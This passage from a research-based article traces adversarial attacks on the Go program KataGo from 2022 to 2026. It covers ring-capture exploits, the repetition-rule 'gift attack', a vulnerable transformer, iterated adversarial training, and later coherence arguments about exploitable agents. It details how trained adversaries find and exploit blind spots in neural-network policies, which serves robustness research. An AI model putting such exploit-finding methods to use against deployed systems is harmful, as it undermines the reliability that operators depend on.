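Wu was more than 70% confident that, even if he had some details wrong, local message passing and scarce data were the main reasons for the weakness. KataGo's judgement of many rings changed dramatically within two months after he added such positions to its training, which supports his view that they had been too rare.

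It seems doubtful that KataGo's network counts every liberty itself, because Wang and colleagues note that a hand-written routine already supplies liberty counts as part of its input. The double counting may instead affect a judgement about the future, such as how many liberties or eyes a group could still gain. Neither Wu nor Wang's team located the counting procedure inside the network.

### Breaking the ring

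The person who started the online debate doubted that miscounting fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo handles those problems when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. He had also found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves, even though the group inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

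Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test. They took one ring built by hand, one from a human's game against KataGo and one based on a game by the adversary. To break each ring, they changed the colour of one stone or of two neighbouring stones, or moved one stone by a single point. They chose changes that didn't affect the best move, which groups were alive or who was winning. In the position from the human's game, the score changed by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo's network gave very different estimates before and after.

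These pairs isolate the ring as the trigger much better than whole games can. In some games, though, KataGo also misjudged groups one stone short of a complete ring, which doesn't quite fit the simplest account of message passing. Counts passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap, so the network may also treat stones as connected when they could easily be joined.

The team then compared the numbers inside the version of the network they had attacked with those inside four earlier and four later versions. The two newest had trained on ring positions. On a position with a ring, the newest version's numbers differed little from the attacked version's up to about layer 11, but clearly from about layer 21. Layer 26 produces 256 separate maps of the board, called channels, and two or three of these differed across the entire board.

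The same channels stood out when the researchers used only the attacked network and compared its responses to a ring and to a broken version of that ring. These channels responded more weakly when the ring was alive. As a check, the researchers made an irrelevant change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

The channels therefore respond to the closed shape, but they may not cause the mistake. The networks begin to differ several layers earlier, and the researchers did not test whether altering the channels would improve the network's estimate. Double counting could produce this pattern, but so could a network that recognised large rings and associated them with safety, because they are nearly always safe in ordinary games.

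### A transformer makes the same mistake

If the weakness came from passing information only between neighbours, a network without this restriction might avoid it. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, every part of the input can draw on every other part within a single layer. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

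Tseng and colleagues then trained a vision transformer from scratch. They kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method but replaced its convolutional layers with a transformer that divides the board into squares of two points by two. They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and 16. Each larger network first trained on the games of the smaller ones and then continued with self-play. No convolutional network supplied any of the games, so the transformer couldn't have copied the weakness from KataGo.

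The transformer needed much more search than KataGo to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate its Elo rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3974 with 65,536 visits, just above it. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The team then trained the adversary further against the transformer. The new version won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, although it had trained against no more than 2,048.

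*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these wins. The adversary staked out the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around the adversary's group at move 248. The transformer captured that group seven moves later, but the adversary moved back into the space and built another group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine, who had already beaten KataGo this way, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. The paper describes this as the easiest of the attacks he reproduced for it.

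The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, where rings are shorter. This is evidence against the explanation that its 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. Tseng and colleagues also built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

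A ten-block convolutional network, trained in the same way for comparison, also lost to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust, but neither network showed any sign of losing the weakness as it improved.

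### Whether self-play is to blame

The transformer experiment shows that networks without convolutions can also misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared weakness comes either from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program may explore little when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way.

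A third group's results suggest that self-play isn't necessary either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven, with three transformer blocks among them. The researchers then tested both networks on 24 of the adversary's games.

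| Test | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in recognising rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Estimated probability of a successful attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Accuracy in recognising ladders, a common tactic | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The convolutional network did badly on rings even though it had never played against itself. The mixed network was trained on the same games and did much better, so design matters. But Ju and colleagues used positions from existing games, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might win far more often, as happened with Tseng's transformer.

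Counting the liberties of large groups may be hard for other kinds of network too. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-based Go program could tell if a move would leave a group with exactly one liberty, and found that it was less accurate for larger groups. This is only weak evidence about KataGo, because the test concerned group size, not rings.

All the networks that misjudged rings had learned from games in which both sides were trying to play well, and such games seldom contain a large ring in danger. The part of Wu's hypothesis about scarce data therefore has more support than the part about convolutions. A network of any design can learn a simple rule that is almost always right and train on too few exceptions to replace it. The design affects how badly the rule fails. This explanation fits the results so far, but neither experiment tested it directly,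 because neither changed how often rings appeared in training.

### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

If weaknesses last because skilled players don't reach the positions that expose them, people should find weaknesses in ordinary positions much sooner. Two older problems with Go programs are consistent with this.

The first tactic many beginners learn is the ladder, a diagonal chase across the board. It can last for dozens of moves but involves almost no choices, because each turn the defender has only one move that might save the stones and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. The defender loses all the chased stones if the ladder reaches the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, but the chase usually ends very badly for the attacker if it reaches other stones of the defender's. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs still misjudge ladders even with thousands of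 visits per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo with hand-written code that works out ladders and passes the results to the network.

The other problem is Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated opening sequence in one corner. A player has to find several unusual moves in it to avoid a disadvantage. Wu dealt with it by adding a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training.

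Tseng and colleagues did not have that collection, so their transformer had both the opening weakness and the ring weakness. They hired professionals to test its strength. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, started the Flying Dagger at move 8 of his first game, had a considerable advantage by move 61, and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer won by four points. The transformer also won the third game, against Yilun Yang, a 7-dan. None of the three games exposed the ring weakness. Li may have known that Go programs struggle with the Flying Dagger, so his win doesn't show how quickly an opponent who didn't know this would find the problem.

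Strong players start ladders and play difficult openings because these can be good choices against anyone. A program that handles them badly loses points in ordinary games, and people notice. Nobody has a similar reason to build a doomed group in the opponent's territory and spend a hundred moves surrounding the stones around it. A trained adversary first showed that an opponent could exploit rings consistently, and Wang's team hadn't heard of the weakness before the adversary found it.

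The comparison with ladders supports the thesis about how people discover programs' weaknesses more than the thesis about how those weaknesses disappear. Ladders arise all the time, yet self-play didn't teach networks to judge them reliably. People noticed the problem because networks often lost games to it, but Wu had to write code to fix it.

A position that training rarely covers becomes a serious weakness only if the program's usual judgement fails there. In the strategy called Mirror Go, for example, one player copies the other's moves across the board's diagonal. Go programs don't usually train against this, but they tend to cope, because sooner or later a move that is good for ordinary reasons also breaks the symmetry.

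To exploit a weakness, an opponent also has to be able to reach a position where it appears. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting its separate groups and then capturing a large white one. Whenever White threatens to keep two groups apart, Black only has to connect them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. The position looks nothing like one from a real game, so the mistake is of little use to an opponent. Rings are easier to reach because KataGo helps to build them, as its stones naturally form one when it surrounds a small enemy group.

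Few weaknesses are known, and people are more likely to find the ones that come up in ordinary play. The number known is therefore not a guide to how many others remain in positions that skilled players avoid.

### Why more search does not rescue KataGo

With unlimited search, KataGo would search every possible game to its end and never make a mistake. Its actual search is limited and depends on the same network that misjudges the ring. If a line of play stops before the capture, the network may still rate the ring as safe and count the line as a likely win.

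The search usually has to reach almost as far ahead as the capture to detect the danger, and the amount of computation needed rises steeply with each extra move. If each player had five plausible moves per turn, there would be 125 sequences of three moves, 15,625 of six and 390,625 of eight. KataGo doesn't examine all sequences equally, so these figures show only how quickly the task grows.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, gave KataGo more visits, and recorded how often it ranked a winning move first. Its opponent in those games was an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Pelrine chose positions where KataGo had its last chance to win and the right and wrong moves were fairly clear.

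| KataGo's visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is better evidence that search helps than KataGo's higher win rate with more visits, because in these positions the ring was already on the board. A program that searches more might win more often only because it builds fewer rings.

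The adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 wins by the earlier version with 25 wins by the finished adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came 6.4 moves before it in the earlier games and 8.4 moves before it in the later ones. The gap was only three moves in six of the earlier games, but at least five in all the later ones. With five plausible moves per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of sequences by 25.

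For the hardest test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to play a winning move. Given a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. KataGo had already lost from these positions despite a very large search, so they are probably harder than most. They also show how little depth extra computation can add. If there are five plausible moves per turn, a thousand times as many visits extend a complete search by only about four moves. On a home computer that needs an hour for ten million visits, a billion would take over four days.

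## December 2022 to the present: training on the missing positions

KataGo may have misjudged rings because its training games seldom contained one in danger, so David Wu began adding such games in December 2022. Until 2024, each repaired version of KataGo beat the adversaries whose positions it had trained on and then lost to new ones. KataGo has since switched to a different kind of network, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new network.

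### Games that start with a ring on the board

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's strategy and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. He added more as Go players found other rings that fooled the program, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides of these games.

In ordinary self-play, the attacking side seldom tries to capture a ring that the network rates as safe. The new starting positions avoided this problem by placing the ring a few moves from capture, so that a short search can find the capture and the result contradicts the network's estimate.

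A Go forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, tracked the effect of this training on successive versions of the network. In one position, the probability the network gave the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three versions. In a harder position, where the ring had a large eye, the network began to learn the correct first move only after about 21 versions. It first had to learn later moves, such as filling the ring's liberties and playing back inside the eye after a capture. The search would not favour the first move until the network rated the positions at the end of the sequence as good.

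By May 2023, the repair had worked against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo's network from that month won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary without any search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary, this time against the repaired network. The new version won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but now built them around the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

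### The gift attack and a larger ring

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They fine-tuned the previous adversary again, this time against newer KataGo networks as they came out. The new adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. It made nearly the same shape inside every ring, and the team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked.

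To find out whether KataGo also had weaknesses unrelated to rings, the team took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. After about 1,700 days of computation on a V100 processor, the adversary won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits, using what the team called the gift attack.

The attack depends on the rule against repeating an earlier board position. Suppose KataGo has one stone inside a group that the adversary is about to lose. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside it, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture the adversary's stone in return, but the version of the rule used in these games forbids this because it would return the board to its state before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses its extra turn to complete a second eye, which saves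 the group.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one such game. KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered the adversary pairs of stones, which at first did no harm. By move 263 the adversary had set up a group that it could save by accepting such an offer, and KataGo made the offer at move 344. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

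The network receives the repetition rule as part of its input, and another input marks moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that changing the rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for a wider audience, he says this is because the rule's exact version is irrelevant in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape also comes up fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and missed the rare exception. Older KataGo networks make the mistake too, so the training on rings didn't cause it.

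Like the miscounted ring, this error comes from a rule that nearly always works but fails in a case that self-play rarely tests. But the gift goes wrong within two or three moves, while the danger to a ring can be much further ahead, so more search stops the gift attack more easily.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate against KataGo at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It built larger, more elongated rings and won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

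| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
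| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The original adversary's share is 10% here rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo than Wang and colleagues did.

The larger-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the older December 2023 network, with KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against that network had won 27%. KataGo had been vulnerable to larger rings all along, but the earlier adversary had learned to make a different shape.

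Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the original attack, also copied these, playing against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit per move, and failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. With the narrow ring attack, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. To win, he had to disguise his last threat to the ring as an attempt to capture other stones, a capture that would itself have been a large gain. The larger ring was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures.

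### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new weakness before he could add it to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by training attackers and defenders in turn, a method called iterated adversarial training.

They began with the unrepaired KataGo network of June 2022 and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

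The defences worked well against the attacks used in their training. With 256 visits per move, each new victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games. The last victim also beat all eight earlier adversaries from these rounds. Forgetting had troubled plain self-play in StarCraft, but it was not the problem here because the victim's training data still included games from every previous round.

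Even so, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate against opponents that play Go very badly, and they remained vulnerable when they searched very little. The ninth adversary, trained against the last victim, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the adversary, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

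An attacker that had taken part in every round might have learned from the sequence of defences, so the team trained two further adversaries that had never played against the intermediate victims. One started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack. It found rings again and won 81% of games against the victim at 512 visits, using 5% as much compute as the victim's training. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at the same setting, using 9% as much compute. Both did poorly when the victim used much more search, and the first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

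*Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these rounds, explains that the first of these adversaries builds its rings by inducing the victim to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays at one of these points, the owner can connect at the other, so strong players value the shape. The victim's usually good judgement about connections thus helps the adversary surround its stones.

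All nine adversaries from the main sequence also attacked rings. They differed in the ring's position and size, and especially in the group they placed inside it. A human would hardly notice these differences and could defend against all nine adversaries in the same way, by capturing the inner group in time. The networks had to learn many of these cases separately.

The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims, which made those victims seem robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of these victims, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three weak adversaries had got stuck during training. Anyone who had stopped after round eight and relied on its adversary's results would have overestimated the defence.

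The final repaired program was also weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Training against adversaries may not explain the whole gap. To keep the experiment simple, the team had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and games that branch off with unusual moves.

### Whether the attacks will run out

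In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one participant had asked early on whether Go programs would turn out like image classifiers, which can be trained to resist particular misleading pictures but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. The participant was more hopeful about Go because the programs' known weaknesses fell into a few clear categories, such as passing and rings, so a program might learn them one at a time until no obvious ones were left. The network would need to learn each category only roughly, because search would correct the remaining errors.

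Rings kept working, which is the strongest evidence against this hope. KataGo trained on rings for more than a year and still lost to larger ones, and nine rounds of defence didn't protect the last victim from a tenth kind of ring. Wu thinks this is because "ring" covers a huge number of situations. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and its stones may connect firmly or loosely. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both, and repeated captures may complicate the fight.

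The choices that Wu lists combine into several hundred types of ring, before counting different sizes and numbers of liberties. He expects each adversary to find one or two types more or less by chance and then stop looking, because it already wins. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. What the network learns from those fights carries over only partly to rings.

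Other evidence suggests that the repairs made attacks harder. The original adversary won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits, while the best ring attack on the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, one of the new adversaries passed 60% against a victim using 256 visits sooner than the original had learned to exploit unrepaired KataGo. But it needed slightly more than four times as much training to advance to a victim using 1,024 visits, and its progress then stalled. The original adversary had advanced to high visits quickly against unrepaired KataGo. The defence had apparently taught the network enough about rings for a larger search to save it in many cases, as the forum participant had hoped.

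The figures for attacks on KataGo itself are less encouraging, because they give no sign that Wu's repairs were steadily increasing the compute needed for a successful attack. The first fine-tuning took 1,155 days on a V100, the second 1,098, and the larger-ring adversary only 293, although it had higher win rates than the second. Tseng and colleagues think the second run was slow because its curriculum was long and because it happened to find a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. Each run also inherited the skills of earlier adversaries, so these figures don't show how much compute a fresh attack would need.

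Tseng and colleagues define a program's resistance to attack as the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that amount, because another attack may need less. Failed attacks don't establish a lower limit, as the stuck adversaries in the nine rounds show. An increase in the computation attackers use could therefore mean that the program has become safer or that they have been searching badly.

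Their other two tests don't depend on how much compute training takes. The first is whether a person of ordinary skill could take over from the program and, without hindsight, reliably get a much better result. All the repaired programs failed it, since an amateur can save the ring nearly every time. The second is how quickly extra search lets the program win. For comparison, the team had each victim play a copy of itself, giving the victim more and more visits while the copy's number stayed fixed. The victims needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

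The two readings are partly compatible. Each repair mostly covers the positions used in training and similar ones, but enough repairs together make attacks less reliable. Whether further repairs would eliminate the weakness depends on how far each one generalises, and nine rounds are too few to tell.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took about 5,100 days on a V100, 18 times as much computation as training the victims. The victims' training took fewer than 300 days, just over 1% of the computation used in KataGo's original training. At an average of about 570 days per attack, finding 500 types of ring one by one would take 285,000 days, or 13 times KataGo's original training. The total would be lower if repairs generalised well or if attacks took less computation to find. Tseng and colleagues propose developing a more efficient way to find attacks, and also suggest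 trying defences other than training against adversaries.

### Other ways to reach the missing positions

Researchers can find positions that self-play misses by using an attacker or by starting games from saved positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes a version of AlphaZero that keeps an archive of positions from its previous games or searches and starts new self-play games from them. This version learned faster than ordinary AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

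The experiments measured strength in ordinary play, not exploitability. The archive can contain only positions that the program's games or searches have already reached. Training games can start repeatedly from a position that arose only once, which helps if the program encountered a dangerous ring but learned little from it. This helps much less with a ring that takes a hundred moves of deliberately bad play to set up.

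Wu has taken the idea to its extreme by training a network on games that all began from one position, a famous problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Ordinary Go programs misjudge the position badly. It includes a huge group that the opponent could capture immediately, but capturing it too early loses a larger fight. Within a week, the network was finding moves that Wu hadn't seen in the published analyses, though the difficulty with this method is knowing which position to choose.

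Training on a wider collection of starting positions can also weaken a program elsewhere. Wu fine-tuned another network for several months on nine-by-nine boards, including many positions that KataGo had misjudged. KataGo's download page, *Extra Networks*, describes it as probably one of the strongest networks for that size, but warns that it will have forgotten how to judge other sizes accurately. Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that even on the small board, the estimates for many lines of play are still questionable.

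Population methods, such as the AlphaStar league, change the opponents instead of the starting positions. A more general method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. In each round, PSRO trains a new policy to beat an equilibrium mixture of the policies in its pool, then adds the new policy to the pool.

Suppose the pool starts with KataGo alone. The first new policy is an adversary that beats KataGo in 97% of games, so the equilibrium mixture consists entirely of the adversary. The next policy has to beat only the adversary, so it might be a poor player that knows how to save a ring. If it always beats the adversary but always loses to KataGo, the three form a cycle, and the equilibrium mixture is about 34% KataGo, 34% adversary and 32% poor player. The fourth policy therefore meets the adversary in about a third of its games, and it must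 both play well and handle rings to beat all three reliably.

If every new policy were an exact best response, PSRO would eventually reach an equilibrium in any finite game, but it might have to add an enormous number of policies first. In Go, looking for each best response takes a long training run that may get stuck, as some of the nine adversaries did. PSRO would make better use of the attacks it found, but finding them would still take a lot of computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing PSRO in Go, along with the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

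Such methods may not be safer. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Rudolph and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports more than 7,000 training runs on five games in which players can't see everything. One was a form of noughts and crosses that hides the opponent's marks. The games were small enough to compute each policy's exploitability exactly, so the results didn't depend on how good an attacker was. Methods built on fictitious play, on regret or on growing pools like that of PSRO did no better than simpler policy gradient methods.

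The comparison undermines the general claim that self-play needs special game-theoretic methods to become hard to exploit, but it can't show that simple self-play would make a Go program safe. In a small game, a policy that keeps some randomness reaches most positions many times during training, whereas random moves in Go almost never produce a ring of stones in danger of capture. Hidden information also creates a different difficulty, because players must often randomise to avoid being predictable, which a perfect Go player never needs to do. The study also didn't test programs that combine a network with a deep search, as KataGo does.

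Researchers can also search for misjudged positions without training a new network to attack the program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for starting situations in which a trained program does badly. In simulated football, it varies where the players and the ball begin and compares the program's result with those of other policies from the same situation. If another policy does much better, the program has made an avoidable mistake. The search keeps a varied collection of such situations instead of only the worst one, and it does not need access to the program's internal workings.

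This method would address two of the problems in Go, the effort each attack takes and an adversary's tendency to stop at the first weakness it can exploit. But a football match can begin with the players in chosen places, while a Go opponent has to reach the position from an empty board, and many misjudged positions may be impossible to force. The method also needs another policy that plays the situation better. If all the available Go programs misjudge a ring in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

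Tseng and colleagues mention letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it, a defence that doesn't require finding the positions in advance. All the attacks so far relied on a victim that had stopped learning and so made the same mistake in game after game. A program that was still learning could correct the mistake before the attack became reliable. Nobody has yet reported testing this on KataGo.

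### KataGo in late 2026

The 2024 figures describe networks that KataGo no longer uses for its main training. Its developers released the first official version to support transformers on 29 July 2026, and self-play switched to transformer networks in the following weeks. In 2024, Ju and colleagues found that transformer designs taken directly from image recognition did not improve an AlphaZero-style program. According to KataGo's training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but a problem in their training is probably still holding them back.

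In mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer named kata1-tf3-b11c768. By then, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games to the current run, including over 400,000 in the previous week.

No attack on these transformers appears to have been published by early December 2026, so their exploitability is unknown. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost to a ring adversary, so the new design may not solve the problem by itself. But that program had trained for a far shorter time and without Wu's ring positions, so its 78% loss rate can't be used to estimate how often the current network would lose.

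KataGo's ratings can't settle the question, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to reduce distortions from non-transitive results. But none of these networks plays to build a ring, so a network could lose every game to a ring adversary without its rating changing.

Games against strong humans provide just as little evidence about rings. In 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo two games to one, apparently without using any known exploit. His win is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength when it starts from behind.

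Work on blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's download page. The page warns that a popular network fine-tuned privately in 2024 may lack the latest corrections. It warns more strongly that a small network, which its creator seems to have optimised for beating superhuman opponents, may be fragile and may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. He said that people usually grasp the idea of a ring after a few examples, while a network needs examples of so many combinations that some rare one will always be missing.

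## What selection by skilled rivals removes and what it leaves

KataGo became stronger than any human by winning games, yet it still had a fault that a novice-level program could exploit. This contradicts an older argument about AI, that competition punishes exploitable behaviour and so successful agents will give their rivals nothing to exploit.

### The claim that competition makes agents coherent

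The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are gambles that give each possible outcome some probability. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists its four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences don't run in a circle (transitivity), small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse them (continuity), and mixing two lotteries with the same amount of a third doesn't change which of the two it prefers (independence). Such an agent behaves as if it had given every outcome ω a number u(ω), called its utility, and ranked lotteries by their average utility. It prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

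Σ L(ω) u(ω) > Σ M(ω) u(ω),

where L(ω) and M(ω) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to ω. Writers on AI call an agent like this coherent.

The theorem doesn't show that real agents meet the conditions. The usual reason to expect that they do is that an agent that doesn't can lose money for nothing. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which sets out the view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If this person will pay $50 for a taxi to each preferred city, they can spend $150 on three rides and end up where they started. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

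The loss can be harder to see. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that u($1 million) is more than 0.9 × u($5 million), and the second means that it is less. Suppose a dealer gives someone with these preferences the 10% chance of $1 million. The person pays a penny to switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. The dealer then rolls a ten-sided die, and nine times in ten both gambles end with nothing. Otherwise, the person now has a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to switch back.

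In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued from examples like these that agents in an economy push one another towards rational behaviour, because adversaries gain by finding an agent's irrationalities and taking its money. Competing species do the same to each other through natural selection. But he added that these pressures can act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected a self-improving AI to go further, because it would examine its own design and remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

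KataGo doesn't examine or redesign itself, so only the part of the argument about competitors applies to it. Omohundro's qualification fits its history well, because until 2022 no competitor was exploiting the way it judged rings, and nothing pushed that judgement to improve.

Yudkowsky's version doesn't depend on competitors. In it, any strong and general process of improvement, whether by the agent, its programmers or its training, will remove behaviour that is clearly worse than some alternative that takes little computation. People should then be unable to predict any large incoherence in an advanced agent, because the agent can also work out and correct anything they can work out with little effort. Arbital lists exceptions. A process could be strong enough to produce an advanced agent and still overlook one form of incoherence. Some incoherences may do the agent no damage. And a system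 might be powerful because it runs a fixed set of algorithms on a lot of hardware, yet be unable to change those algorithms.

KataGo fits the last description closely, so its failure doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, but it does show that the exceptions matter in practice. Anyone who has read about the ring attack can predict KataGo's mistake, and one ordinary move often prevents it, yet years of training didn't correct it.

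In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) treats coherence as a pressure that may be strong or weak. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature twitching on the ground is coherent if it wants to make those exact twitches. Grace replies that the pressure depends on the preferences an agent actually has. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had at $5. If it cares about money and gym access, it has a reason to change.

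Grace says the pressure can act through the agent's own efforts, through the people or selection process that produces the agent, or through competition with more coherent agents, but she doesn't know how strong it is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million. Levine is similarly cautious in a 2026 version of the argument, writing that competition may, over time, select for agents that behave like maximisers.

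In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists four conditions that must hold before pressure toward coherence changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, want to correct it because of the possible loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. There must also be a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make the problem a priority, or the pressure may be too weak to matter.

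### Critics of the claim

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does mention them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. A dealer could offer the agent the album in exchange for the egg plus a dollar, and then offer the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent that accepted both offers would lose a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it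 has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. Thornley argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule protects it from every such trick without ever making it act against its preferences.

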